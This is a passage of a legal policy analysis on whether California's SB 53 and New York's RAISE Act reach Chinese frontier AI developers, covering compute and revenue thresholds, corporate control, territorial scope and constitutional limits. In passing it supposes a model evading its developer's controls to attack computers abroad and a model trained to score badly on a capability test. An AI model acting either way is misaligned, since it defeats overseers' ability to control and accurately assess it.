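Hochul's approval memorandum gives a general reason, that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". In the passages quoted in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025), she promises clarifications, published frameworks and incident reports, and doesn't mention distillation or China. The test most likely disappeared because Hochul insisted on California's definitions, which had no such test, and not because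 anyone objected to it in particular.

The sponsors, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, publicly emphasized that they had won back the 72-hour deadline for incident reports and a new office to oversee the law. Bores said they had shown that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety", according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025).

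Lapowsky, in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, says that legislators had included the distillation clause so that a company like DeepSeek would still be subject to New York's rules. The article quotes one person who had seen Hochul's proposal as saying of the clause, "They just let China off the hook". But the remark overstates what the clause would have done, because DeepSeek was far from the $100 million total.

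The loss of the spending test probably matters more. City & State notes that the test would have covered AI companies in countries such as China that generally have lower revenues. If K3's successor takes more than 10^26 operations and costs over $100 million to train, Moonshot would have had the full set of duties under the original act, whatever its revenue. Under the amended act, it has the heavier duties only if it passes the $500 million revenue test.

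### Who can change the definitions

California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year and send the legislature any recommended changes. Its first report is due by 1 January 2027. The department cannot adopt its own recommendations, so a change would require a new law, and a bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028.

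SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, lists what the department must consider. The department should prefer definitions that are simple, that let developers know early whether the law applies to them, and that outsiders can verify. It must also follow any definition in federal law or regulation, to the extent that doing so fits the purposes of the act.

Those aims conflict for Chinese models. A developer knows its planned training compute in advance, but outsiders often can't check it. Outsiders can test a finished model's capabilities, which the developer can't be sure of before training. A revived distillation test would be hard to verify because the best evidence would be in the developer's own files.

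The review could even lead to a threshold that Chinese developers are less likely to meet. The department has to consider whether "frontier model" still describes models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". If it takes that to mean the largest training runs, it might recommend raising the threshold, since training Grok 4 took about five times the compute of the current one. If it looks at ability, there is a good case that K3 is already at the frontier.

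SB 53 offers some support for lowering the threshold. Its findings acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that legislators may then need to act. LawAI, a legal research group, had already warned in its comments on the draft report by Newsom's experts that distillation and efficiency gains could leave models that merit attention below a fixed compute threshold. It urged that policy include a way to update the threshold.

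The new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can make binding rules, an authority that Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls broad. The office may "implement the provisions" of the act and consider additional reporting or publication requirements. But the act itself sets the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million. An agency can fill gaps in a statute but cannot rewrite it, so a rule that lowered either number would very probably fail in court.

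The office could plausibly use its gap-filling power to decide by rule whether the compute used for synthetic data and separate teacher models counts toward the threshold, which might settle whether ByteDance's reported model is covered. It could not use that power to impose duties on the developer of a model clearly below 10^26, because the act applies only to frontier models.

The office might also learn about Chinese companies and their models without placing any duty on the companies. It could try to require American frontier developers to report large-scale distillation of their models, arguing that this would "facilitate safety and transparency", the purpose the act gives for extra reporting.

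The office would have to go through the legislature to change the definitions, as in California. The amended text from the New York State Senate requires the office to publish a yearly report, starting in January 2028, that includes any updates it recommends to the act.

### What other thresholds would catch

If training a general-purpose model took more than 10^25 operations, the European Union presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and its developer has extra duties. That threshold is a tenth of the American one. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that US bills often set their compute thresholds high and add a cost or revenue test.

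K3 would be well above a threshold of 10^25 operations, as would ByteDance's reported model if it is anywhere near the size described. Meituan's LongCat 2.0 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro are almost exactly at that threshold. V4 Pro's estimate is only 3% below it and excludes all compute used after pretraining, so the true total is probably above it. GLM-5 would need nearly 50% more compute than its estimate to be covered, while Kimi K2, V4 Flash and Qwen3-235B would remain well below the threshold.

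A lower threshold would also bring in models that nobody now considers close to the frontier. It could cover any new model trained on the scale of GPT-4, although the California Legislature said in SB 53's findings that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. The extra burden on a developer with low revenue would be small, though, mainly publishing a short transparency report and reporting serious incidents.

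The bigger weakness is that the threshold would soon be out of date. Another 2.5-fold efficiency gain, like the one Moonshot reports for K3, would let a developer match K3 with about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the European threshold.

A capability test would depend on what a model can do, so a regulator would not have to establish its training compute or prove distillation. JOLT Digest's *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) includes benchmark scores among the possible ways to distinguish models. Which Chinese models such a test caught would depend heavily on the benchmark:

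- On GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, a cut-off at Claude Fable 5's score would catch K3, which did slightly better by Moonshot's own account.
- On a test of hacking ability, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 would be a strong candidate. Ruberry reports a warning from Anthropic that it rivals Claude Mythos, although Z.ai's earlier GLM-5 falls below even the European compute threshold.
- On a general ranking, a rule covering the top 15 models on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard in February 2026 would have caught DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, all of which TechInformed places in that group.

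A capability test would therefore probably reach more Chinese developers than a threshold of 10^25. The test would be harder to run, because someone would have to choose the tasks, keep them secret enough that developers couldn't train on the answers, and raise the cut-off as ordinary models improved. A developer might also train a model to do badly on the test.

A regulator also could not test a model that a company kept for internal use in China. To keep the duties that begin during training, legislators would still need a compute threshold, perhaps combined with a capability test to cover efficient models at release.

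## The revenue test and corporate ownership

Only frontier developers with revenue above $500 million have the heavier duties, and only they can face penalties under either law.

Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Meituan pass the revenue test easily. DeepSeek probably passes too, because its founder also controls a hedge fund whose revenue counts. Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax fell well short in 2025, but all three grew quickly in 2026, the year that counts when New York's law takes effect.

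### How the test works

The test has four steps:

1. Confirm that the company is a frontier developer. If it isn't, its revenue is irrelevant.
2. Identify its affiliates, meaning those linked to it by control.
3. Add up the gross revenue of the developer and all its affiliates for the preceding calendar year.
4. Compare the total with $500 million.

Neither law limits the revenue test to sales of AI, or to sales in the state or the United States. On its face, the test includes revenue from food deliveries in Chengdu.

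Gross revenue is income before costs, so a company can meet the threshold while losing money. Money from investors is not revenue under ordinary accounting. DeepSeek raised at least 100 billion yuan (about $15 billion) in its second funding round, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026). None of that money counts toward the threshold, even though it is 30 times as large.

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) describes its intended targets as "well-resourced frontier developers", but revenue is only a rough guide to what a developer can afford. DeepSeek spent about 11 billion yuan ($1.6 billion) on AI infrastructure in the first seven months of 2026, when its revenue was 475 million yuan ($71 million), as 张 reports in *报道：DeepSeek前七个月营收4.75亿元、同比增长10倍，API毛利率达82.9%*.

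Both laws pool the revenue of affiliates but not their training compute. If Moonshot crossed the compute threshold, a company that controlled it would not become a frontier developer as a result. Two sister companies could each train a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and stay below the threshold. But New York's definition of "person" includes a "group of persons acting in concert", which might cover two companies that train one model together.

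Duties that arise in 2026 depend on revenue from 2025. From 1 January 2027, both laws use revenue from 2026. Neither law sets an exchange rate, which could matter in a close case. $500 million was about 3.6 billion yuan at the average rate for 2025 and about 3.4 billion yuan in the summer of 2026.

### The large groups

Alibaba's revenue for the year to March 2026 was 1,023.67 billion yuan (more than $140 billion), according to LongPort's *Alibaba-W released its annual performance, with revenue of 1,023.67 billion yuan*. That is over 280 times the threshold. Alibaba's financial year doesn't match the calendar year, but its revenue in the March quarter alone was about $34 billion.

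ByteDance, Tencent and Meituan each take in tens of billions of dollars or more a year, mostly from businesses such as advertising, games and food delivery. None could avoid the revenue test by moving its AI team into a subsidiary with no sales, because the parent's revenue would still count.

The result matters most for ByteDance, because some of the heavier duties apply before a model is released. If its reported training run meets the compute threshold, SB 53 already requires the company to publish a framework.

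### The four start-ups

Start-ups usually publicize an annualized figure, often called ARR, instead of the revenue they have received. 晚点LatePost's *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO* explains that ARR can mean yearly income from subscriptions, or recent revenue of every kind scaled up to a full year. Z.ai and MiniMax have not made clear which they mean. Either way, a company that reaches an ARR of $1 billion in September will not have $1 billion in revenue that year.

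The last column of the table estimates revenue for 2026 by assuming that the latest annualized rate held until December.

| Company | Revenue in 2025 | Reported revenue in 2026 | Latest annualized rate | Estimated revenue in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | $106 million | $142 million, January to June | $1.6 billion, August | $810–940 million |
| MiniMax | Well below $500 million | $117 million, January to June | Over $800 million, August | $450–520 million |
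| Moonshot | Probably below $100 million | None | Over $1 billion, September | $450–600 million |
| DeepSeek, without affiliates | About $7 million | $71 million, January to July | $1 billion, September | $400–490 million |

Z.ai, MiniMax and DeepSeek each have a one-month gap between their reported revenue and the latest rate. The lower estimate includes no revenue for that month, and the higher one includes revenue at the latest rate. Moonshot's range is wider because it is based entirely on annualized rates, which passed $100 million in early March, $200 million in April and $300 million in June.

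The 2026 figures for Z.ai and MiniMax come from LatePost, and Z.ai's 2025 revenue comes from *China’s Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* (Gordon, 2026). The DeepSeek figures come from two articles in The Information, *DeepSeek’s Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025* and *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising*. Moonshot's April and June rates come from *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026), and its latest rate comes from *IPO前夜，月之暗面还埋着一颗7亿美元的雷* (新立场, 2026).

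Z.ai will very probably pass the revenue test for 2026, even if its average revenue rate in the second half of the year is less than half the rate it reported for August. The other three companies are too close to call. DeepSeek on its own would fall just short if its sales stayed flat from September, but it would pass with an average rate of about $1.2 billion over the last four months.

A regulator could check these figures much more easily than training compute. Z.ai and MiniMax are listed in Hong Kong and have to publish accounts. Moonshot has filed confidentially to list there, and DeepSeek is preparing to list in Shanghai. But accounts for 2026 will come out months after 1 January 2027, so a company with revenue near the threshold will have to judge for itself whether the heavier duties apply.

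### What "control" means

Affiliation depends on control, which neither law defines. Both laws closely follow the definition of "affiliate" in US securities rules, so a court would probably start with the definition of control in those rules, which is the power to direct a company's management and policies, whether through voting shares, a contract or some other means.

Other laws define control more mechanically. Under the California Consumer Privacy Act, control means owning more than half of any class of voting shares, controlling the election of most directors, or having the power to exercise a controlling influence over management. New York's insurance law presumes that a holder of 10% of the voting shares has control, but the holder can rebut that presumption. The state's Department of Financial Services administers the insurance law and also houses the RAISE Act office, which might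 borrow the 10% presumption if it defined "control" by rule.

Under the securities definition, voting power matters more than the share of profits. The main facts would be who appoints most of the board, who can dismiss the chief executive, and who approves the budget and large training runs. An agreement among shareholders to vote together could also create control. Investors often have a veto over a sale of the company or an issue of new shares, but courts usually treat such vetoes as protection for the investment rather than control.

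### Alibaba's stake in Moonshot

Alibaba disclosed in its 2024 annual report that it had paid about $800 million for roughly 36% of Moonshot, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Alibaba Becomes Major Shareholder in 'China's OpenAI' Moonshot*. The stake was in preferred shares, and later funding rounds may have diluted it, as 新立场 (2026) notes in *一把爆赚千亿，阿里投遍AI，能否再造阿里系*. Moonshot raised over $2 billion in May 2026 at a valuation above $20 billion. If that money all bought new shares and Alibaba bought none, its stake would have fallen to around 32%. Other rounds have probably reduced it further.

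A stake of that size is less than a majority but well above the 10% at which New York presumes control of an insurer. It may or may not count as control under the securities definition. A shareholder with a third of the votes can dominate a company whose other owners each hold small stakes, but has much less power if a founder and a few large investors hold the rest.

Moonshot looks more like the second kind of company. Its investors also include Tencent, Meituan, China Mobile and the venture capital firm HSG, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). 财闻's *月之暗面增资 增幅达417.09%* (2026) reports that the company register lists the founder, Yang Zhilin, as legal representative, the person whose signature can bind a Chinese company. Alibaba also competes with Moonshot, though this is weaker evidence because a group can own competing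 products. In the week that Moonshot paused new subscriptions because it was short of computing power, Alibaba released a preview of its own Qwen3.8-Max in several products.

On the public evidence, Alibaba probably does not control Moonshot. To be more certain, a regulator would need Moonshot's articles of association and any agreements among its shareholders. Osawa reports in *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO* that Moonshot replaced its overseas holding company with a Chinese structure before filing to list, so older documents may be out of date.

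The Hong Kong listing should help show who controls Moonshot. Hong Kong's rules treat anyone with 30% or more of the votes as a controlling shareholder, and a prospectus must identify such shareholders. That label would not bind an American court, but Moonshot would find it awkward to deny that control in New York.

New York's disclosure rules will be less useful. The *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a privately held large frontier developer to disclose everyone who owns 5% or more of it, but a publicly traded one only has to disclose owners of 50% or more. After going public, Moonshot would not have to disclose a stake like Alibaba's. The duty also applies only to companies that are already large frontier developers, so the filings can't help the state decide whether Moonshot is one.

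Whether Alibaba controls Moonshot matters most for 2025, when Moonshot's own revenue was far below the $500 million threshold. If its own revenue exceeds that amount in 2026, Moonshot will meet the revenue test whether or not Alibaba controls it.

### High-Flyer and DeepSeek

The case for counting High-Flyer's revenue with DeepSeek's is much stronger. Liang Wenfeng founded both companies and holds a majority stake in High-Flyer, according to Hedgeweek's *High-Flyer posts 57% gain as China’s quant hedge funds outperform* (2026). IT之家 puts his direct and indirect stake in DeepSeek at about 67%. Two companies are affiliates if the same person controls both, so High-Flyer does not need to own any part of DeepSeek.

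DeepSeek's recent fundraising has not weakened Liang's position. The outside investors in the second round hold their interest through a partnership that owns 17.3% of DeepSeek, Yicai Global reports in *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. Liang owns 99% of the company that manages the partnership, and the investors have no votes in DeepSeek, according to 郑 (2026) in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*. Some of them asked for better terms but found essentially no room to negotiate, 杨 (2026) writes in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*.

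High-Flyer's revenue is less certain. Hedgeweek cites an estimate of more than $700 million for 2025, which The Edge Singapore says assumes a 1% management fee and a 20% performance fee. A rough check supports the estimate. High-Flyer managed more than 70 billion yuan after an average return of 56.6%. If no new money came in, it started the year with about 45 billion yuan and gained about 25 billion. At those rates, its fees would have been around 5.6 billion yuan, or $780 million. A performance fee of 12% would have been enough to reach $500 million.

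The true figure could still be lower. Many funds charge performance fees only on returns above a benchmark, and Chinese funds of this kind returned about 35% on average that year. High-Flyer also stopped raising outside money several years ago, so some of its assets may belong to Liang and his colleagues, who might pay reduced fees or none. The investment gains belong to the funds' investors and aren't High-Flyer's revenue, except perhaps gains on its own money.

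DeepSeek's 2025 revenue was about $7 million alone and probably over $700 million combined with High-Flyer's. The combined total for 2026 depends less on High-Flyer's performance. A 1% management fee on 70 billion yuan is about $100 million. Added to DeepSeek's estimated revenue of $400–490 million, that would bring the total to $500–590 million, even without performance fees.

The laws do not require affiliates to be in the same business, although DeepSeek might object that a hedge fund's fees have nothing to do with AI safety. The two companies also had a close financial connection. High-Flyer was DeepSeek's only source of funding until June 2026, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*. Liang could end the affiliation by giving up control of either company.

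### State-backed laboratories and state-owned companies

A government ministry that trained a frontier model would almost certainly have no duties under New York's RAISE Act, because the act's list of who counts as a "person" ends with "any other nongovernmental organization". California's SB 53 does not define "person", so the state's courts would have to use general rules of interpretation to decide whether the law covers a ministry.

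DeepSeek and Moonshot are private companies, and having some state-backed investors does not make them part of the government. The state-owned telecom operators China Mobile and China Telecom hold about 1.3% and 0.5% of DeepSeek through the second-round partnership, without voting rights. China's national AI fund invested in the first round outside Liang's partnership, but it contributed less than 2% of the money.

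State-owned companies such as China Telecom, which has trained its own language models, are a harder case. The definition covers any "company" or "corporation" regardless of who owns it, and US courts normally treat a state-owned company as legally separate from its government. China Telecom could argue that the word "other" implies everything on the list is nongovernmental. Covering state-owned companies seems the better reading, because the alternative would exempt a commercial business just because of its owner.

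A government-backed research institute, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, has a better argument that it falls outside the definition. The outcome would depend on whether it has its own legal status, who appoints its director, and how much officials direct its work.

Government ownership could also affect the revenue test. Two companies are affiliates if they are "under common control", and the definition does not require the controller to be a "person". Under a literal reading, the revenue of China's other centrally owned companies could count toward that of a small state-owned AI developer. A court might well resist that result if the companies operated independently.

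### Coverage by company

The table shows the position in early December 2026, with the confidence in each entry in brackets. The last column assumes the company starts or completes a frontier model in 2027.

| Company | Compute test | Revenue test | Category now | Category in 2027 with a frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Possibly met by a run in progress (low) | Met (high) | Possibly a large frontier developer (low) | Large frontier developer (high) |
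| Alibaba | Probably not met (medium) | Met (high) | Probably not covered (medium) | Large frontier developer (high) |
| Tencent | Probably not met (low) | Met (high) | Probably not covered (low) | Large frontier developer (high) |
| Meituan | Not met (high) | Met (high) | Not covered (high) | Large frontier developer (high) |
| DeepSeek | Not met (high) | Probably met in 2025 and 2026, with High-Flyer (medium) | Not covered (high) | Probably a large frontier developer (medium) |
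| Moonshot | Probably not met (medium) | Not met in 2025, unless Alibaba has control (medium); 2026 too close to call (low) | Probably not covered (medium) | Frontier developer, possibly large (low) |
| Z.ai | Probably not met (medium) | Not met in 2025 (high); probably met in 2026 (medium) | Probably not covered (medium) | Probably a large frontier developer (medium) |
| MiniMax | Probably not met (medium) | Not met in 2025 (high); 2026 too close to call (low) | Probably not covered (medium) | Frontier developer, possibly large (low) |

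## Offering a model in California or New York

A state's law applies to a company only if the company meets the definition of a frontier developer and has some connection with that state. New York's statute specifies the connection, while California's leaves it to the courts. If a Chinese developer trained a frontier model and offered it to people in either state, that state's law would very probably apply. Either law is much less likely to apply to a model the company uses only in China.

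### New York's clause and California's silence

Under section 1425, the RAISE Act covers a frontier model only if it is "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, "in whole or in part". "In part" sets no minimum, so on a literal reading a single New York customer could be enough.

New York's act covers a model only if someone builds, offers or runs it in the state, so a large Alibaba office in Manhattan would not by itself bring Qwen models under the act. But once New Yorkers can use a model, the duties extend to what its developer does with that model elsewhere, such as testing it for dangerous capabilities in Hangzhou.

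SB 53 has no such clause, and lawyers disagree about whether it applies outside California. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* concludes that SB 53 "may have extraterritorial application". Cooley notes that California courts generally presume that state laws do not apply outside the state. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) adds that Governor Newsom framed the law as a blueprint beyond the state's borders, but other states could copy the law without it applying there.

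An existing California law on training data covers AI systems "made publicly available to Californians", according to a bill digest published by CalMatters. A regulator could argue that legislators left those words out of SB 53 because they wanted a wider law. A developer could answer that the omission is weak evidence that they meant SB 53 to apply worldwide.

### The presumption against reaching conduct elsewhere

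The leading case is the Supreme Court of California's *Sullivan v. Oracle Corp* (2011). Three instructors who trained Oracle's customers sued the company over unpaid overtime. They lived in Colorado and Arizona and had each worked between 20 and 110 days in California from 2001 to 2004. The court held that California's overtime law covered the full days and weeks they worked in the state. It rejected their claim under California's Unfair Competition Law for work in other states.

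The court presumed that legislators did not mean a statute to govern events outside California unless an intention to do so was "clearly expressed or reasonably to be inferred" from its language, purpose, subject matter or history. It then asked which conduct created the liability and where that conduct took place. Oracle's managers had decided at their California headquarters not to treat the instructors as eligible for overtime, but a mistaken policy was not unlawful in itself. The unlawful act was the failure to pay overtime, and the agreed facts did not show that this failure took place in California.

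A regulator could argue against the presumption that SB 53 doesn't apply to conduct abroad. SB 53 directs courts to construe it liberally, and a catastrophe caused by a model in Beijing could hurt people in Los Angeles. But the presumption probably holds, because many state laws address dangers that can start elsewhere and nothing in SB 53 clearly extends it to conduct abroad.

That helps a Chinese developer less than it might seem, because offering a model to Californians is not purely foreign conduct. The violation would be deploying the model without publishing a transparency report, and "deploy" means making the model available to someone. If that person is in California, at least part of the deployment happens there.

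The developer might argue that its failure to publish the report took place in Beijing. A court would probably reject this argument, because it would exempt every out-of-state seller from state disclosure rules. In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), the California Supreme Court applied California's privacy law to a brokerage whose staff in Georgia recorded telephone calls with California clients. *Sullivan* repeats the general principle from *Kearney* that a company doing business in many states ordinarily has to learn and follow the law of each.

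### Four kinds of contact

If a Chinese company has trained a model above the compute threshold and passes the revenue test, how clearly each state's law applies depends on what the company does in that state.

New York's law applies most clearly when a developer offers its model through **an app or website open to residents**, because the developer has made the model available for use and some of the users are in the state. The developer would have to publish a frontier AI framework, publish a transparency report when it deploys the model, and file New York's disclosure statement.

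California could still have an advantage because its law took effect earlier. If New Yorkers can already use a model before the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, its developer would probably not need a transparency report under that Act until it next substantially updates the model. SB 53 has applied since the start of 2026, so a frontier model released to Californians this year should already have a report. The other duties, such as incident reporting, do not depend on a new release.

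**A paid API sold to a company in the state.** An API lets a customer's software send requests to the model. Selling API access is the strongest case for applying either law, and the two apply about equally clearly. The developer has a contract, a billing address and regular payments, so it can hardly argue that it did not know where the customer was. The duties are the same as for an app.

Giving a San Francisco testing firm a preview account would not trigger the report, because access for evaluation does not count as deployment. The seller may be a subsidiary in Singapore rather than the company that trained the model. That should matter little for scope in New York, because section 1425 does not specify who must deploy the model. California would have to show that the developer made the model available through its subsidiary, which is probably not difficult when the subsidiary exists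 to sell it.

Whether an office or research staff brings a company under the act depends on the work the staff do. If engineers in New York help train a frontier model, the company has developed it partly in the state, and the act applies even if the company never releases it. A sales team for cloud storage would not bring the company under the act.

California's law applies most clearly to staff because, unlike New York's, it protects safety employees from retaliation and requires developers to notify them of their rights. An employee can seek an injunction in the county where the violation occurred, or where the person accused lives or does business, which suggests that legislators had California workplaces in mind. *Sullivan* supports applying such rules to work done in the state, regardless of the employee's nationality. It also implies that having an office in California does not subject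 everything a company does in Beijing to California law.

New York's rule on servers is again clearer than California's, because a model running on a server in New York is "operating" there, even if all its users are elsewhere. A server that only stores the weights is different, because storage is not one of the three activities in section 1425, although both laws mention it in their definitions of catastrophic risk.

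If a large developer runs a server in New York itself, the most direct consequence is that it must file a disclosure statement. Section 1428 bars it from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current one. In California, a server would mostly be evidence that the developer deployed or used the model partly in the state.

### What contacts the companies have

All four companies have some contact with the two states, but of different kinds.

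| Company | App or website | Paid API | Office or research staff | Servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Yes | Yes | None known | None known; its privacy policy places user data in China |
| Moonshot | Yes, Kimi | Yes | None known | None known |
| Alibaba | Yes, Qwen Chat | Yes, through Alibaba Cloud | Offices in the San Francisco Bay Area | A cloud region in Silicon Valley; unclear which Qwen models run there |
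| ByteDance | Doubao is mainly for China; other apps, such as the video editor CapCut, are open to Americans | Sells models abroad through BytePlus; US access to the largest ones is uncertain | Offices in both states; has advertised jobs on its Seed model team in San Jose | Unclear for its Seed models |

DeepSeek and Moonshot depend almost entirely on selling access from abroad, so the territorial question for them depends on whether they offer a frontier model to residents of California or New York. Alibaba has the broadest connection with California, since it could offer a model, employ staff and run servers there. Its New York Stock Exchange listing does not count as developing, deploying or operating a model.

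ByteDance is the most important case because the model it is reportedly training is the most likely to cross the compute threshold. ByteDance may never offer that model to Americans. But if researchers in San Jose worked on the training, part of the development took place in California, and the state could argue that SB 53 already requires a framework, months before any release. There is no public evidence of who worked on the training, and a court might require more than a minor contribution before treating the whole project as developed in California.

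ByteDance's New York offices would count under New York's law only if people there worked on the model, and there is no comparable sign that they did.

### Blocking users

A developer with no staff or servers in New York could probably avoid the RAISE Act by ensuring that its model is not "deployed" there. It would have to block the app and website in the state, refuse API customers there, and stop resellers from supplying New Yorkers.

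The same steps should work in California if the presumption holds, since no relevant conduct would remain in the state. They would offer less protection if a court interpreted SB 53's silence on its territorial reach to mean that the law covers frontier developers everywhere.

A developer can't block every user in California or New York, because users can disguise their location and internet addresses don't reliably show which state someone near a border is in. Anthropic, which restricts access from China, has alleged that thousands of fraudulent accounts got around its restrictions to distil its models. A developer that made a serious effort to block users could fairly argue that it had not made its model available to the few who got through. That argument would be weak if the developer took their payments and ignored their New York billing addresses. Neither statute contains an express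 defence for reasonable efforts, though New York's regulator could clarify the point by rule.

Blocking California and New York also means giving up a large market. The two states have about a sixth of the US population, and California has many of the companies most likely to buy a new model. A developer below the revenue threshold would avoid only light duties by blocking, so it would have less reason to block than a larger company.

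The block would not affect copies outside the developer's control. If the weights are public, anyone can download the model and run it in New York, which raises the separate question of who has deployed it.

### Internal use in China

SB 53 requires a large developer to send California summaries of its assessments of risk from "internal use of its frontier models", with no limit on where that use takes place. If ByteDance used an unreleased frontier model in Beijing to write software, the requirement as worded would cover any assessment it made of the risks.

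The first argument for applying them is based on the act's purpose. A model can be dangerous before release, for example if it evades its developer's controls and attacks computers abroad. The legislature's findings, in AGORA's copy of the act, mention companies' internal research and the public's need to know more about frontier capabilities. A regulator could also argue that the violation happens in California because the summary was due there.

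That last argument is too broad, because if a missing document were enough, California could regulate any conduct in the world by requiring a report on it. Under *Sullivan*, a court would more likely look at the underlying activity, which in this example involves a Chinese company, its employees and its computers in Beijing. Without a clear statement from the legislature, California probably cannot require the summary from a developer with no other connection to the state.

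The answer is less certain if the company sells another frontier model in California. SB 53 places the duty on the developer and refers to "its frontier models" without excluding those kept abroad. A regulator could argue that a company accepts all of the law's duties by choosing to do business in California. The developer would reply that selling one model in California does not bring its use of a different model into the state. *Sullivan* slightly favours the developer, because Oracle's California headquarters did not bring its instructors' work in other states under California law.

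The answer is clearer in New York. A model built, used and kept entirely in China falls outside section 1425, even if its developer sells an older model in New York. If the developer offers the same model to New Yorkers, the act covers it, and the developer apparently must report its assessments of the model's internal use in China.

### Interstate commerce after *Ross*

Even if a state law covers a developer's conduct, the US Constitution may prevent the state from applying it. The Commerce Clause gives Congress power over trade among the states and with foreign nations. Courts also read it as limiting state action when Congress has not acted, a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause.

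The Supreme Court narrowed that doctrine in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very tight confinement, wherever the farm was. Since the state imports most of its pork, out-of-state farmers would bear most of the cost. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023) explains that all nine justices rejected a rule that would almost automatically forbid state laws that in practice control commerce outside the state.

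The justices split over a second test, known as *Pike* balancing after a 1970 case. A neutral law fails this test if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. Five justices thought the pork producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden. One of the five, Amy Coney Barrett, still voted to uphold the law because she did not think a court could weigh economic costs against a moral interest in animal welfare. The test therefore survives, and a challenger to an AI law could argue that public safety is easier to weigh than a moral interest.

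The states' best argument is that their laws burden a distant company less than the pork law, which required farmers to change how they kept pigs. An AI developer can leave its model unchanged and publish a document, although a large developer must also follow the framework it writes. Goldsmith and Volokh argue in *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause* that online companies have the same choices as the farmers: comply everywhere, run a separate service for the state, or leave its market. Courts once assumed that a website could not exclude users from one state, and a federal court relied on that assumption in 1997 to strike down a New York internet law. But companies now routinely adjust what they offer by location.

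*The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, from a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, argues that state rules on model development impose costs elsewhere that substantially outweigh their local benefits. It also argues that developers have few ways to reduce those costs, and that states should regulate harmful uses within their borders instead. The argument has some merit, because a company trains a large model once for the whole world and can't follow its California framework only when training for California.

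Elon Musk's company xAI has made a related argument in court against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. It objects that the law covers any AI system affecting even one Colorado resident, and that compliance would mean redesigning, retraining or constraining its Grok model, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. The objection about changing the model would be much weaker against SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which let developers choose their own safety methods. The US Justice Department joined the case in April 2026, but its own claim rests on the Equal Protection Clause (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*).

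*Ross* did not give states unlimited power over business elsewhere. American Innovators Network's *State AI Regulation Under the DCC* (2025), a legal analysis from an industry group, cites a ruling that year in which a federal appeals court struck down a Minnesota law controlling the prices drug manufacturers charged wholesalers, because the sales took place outside the state. That decision concerned prices and does not bind federal courts in California or New York. The same group's *AIN Outlines Constitutional Guardrails to Protect Little Tech* also cites a footnote in *Ross* suggesting that the Constitution may limit a state's territorial authority even where the Commerce Clause does not.

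These limits matter most where the two laws reach models used outside the state. Requiring a report on a model sold to a company in Fresno resembles the pork law because it sets a condition for selling in the state. Requiring summaries about a model used only in Beijing looks more like Minnesota's attempt to control sales elsewhere. For this reason, Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* suggests that New York's territorial clause may make its law more likely to survive a challenge. A California court could reduce the risk to SB 53 by reading it narrowly.

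### Foreign commerce and foreign affairs

*Ross* concerned trade between states. Courts examine state burdens on foreign trade more closely, because one state's rule can draw the whole country into a dispute. In *Japan Line v. County of Los Angeles* (1979), the Supreme Court struck down a California property tax on Japanese shipping containers, partly because the tax prevented the federal government from speaking "with one voice" on foreign trade.

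That principle has limits. In *Barclays Bank v. Franchise Tax Board* (1994), the Court upheld California's method of taxing multinational groups on a share of their worldwide income, despite protests from foreign governments. Congress had known about the method and not stopped it, and the executive branch's statements of disapproval lacked the force of law. By the same reasoning, President Trump's 2025 order criticising state AI laws would probably not be enough to defeat either frontier law.

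A Chinese developer's best precedent is *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003). California had required insurers doing business there to disclose policies that they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945. The Supreme Court struck down the law 5–4 because it interfered with the president's agreements with Germany and other countries on settling Holocaust-era claims. SB 53 is also a California disclosure law, and it too could require information about a foreign company's activities abroad.

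The states' best answer is that *Garamendi* involved a direct conflict with an established federal policy. No comparable agreement with China appears to govern what AI developers must disclose, and the two state laws apply to American and foreign companies alike. The states' position would weaken if the United States and China agreed to handle AI incidents confidentially between governments, or if Chinese law prohibited a company from disclosing information that a state required.

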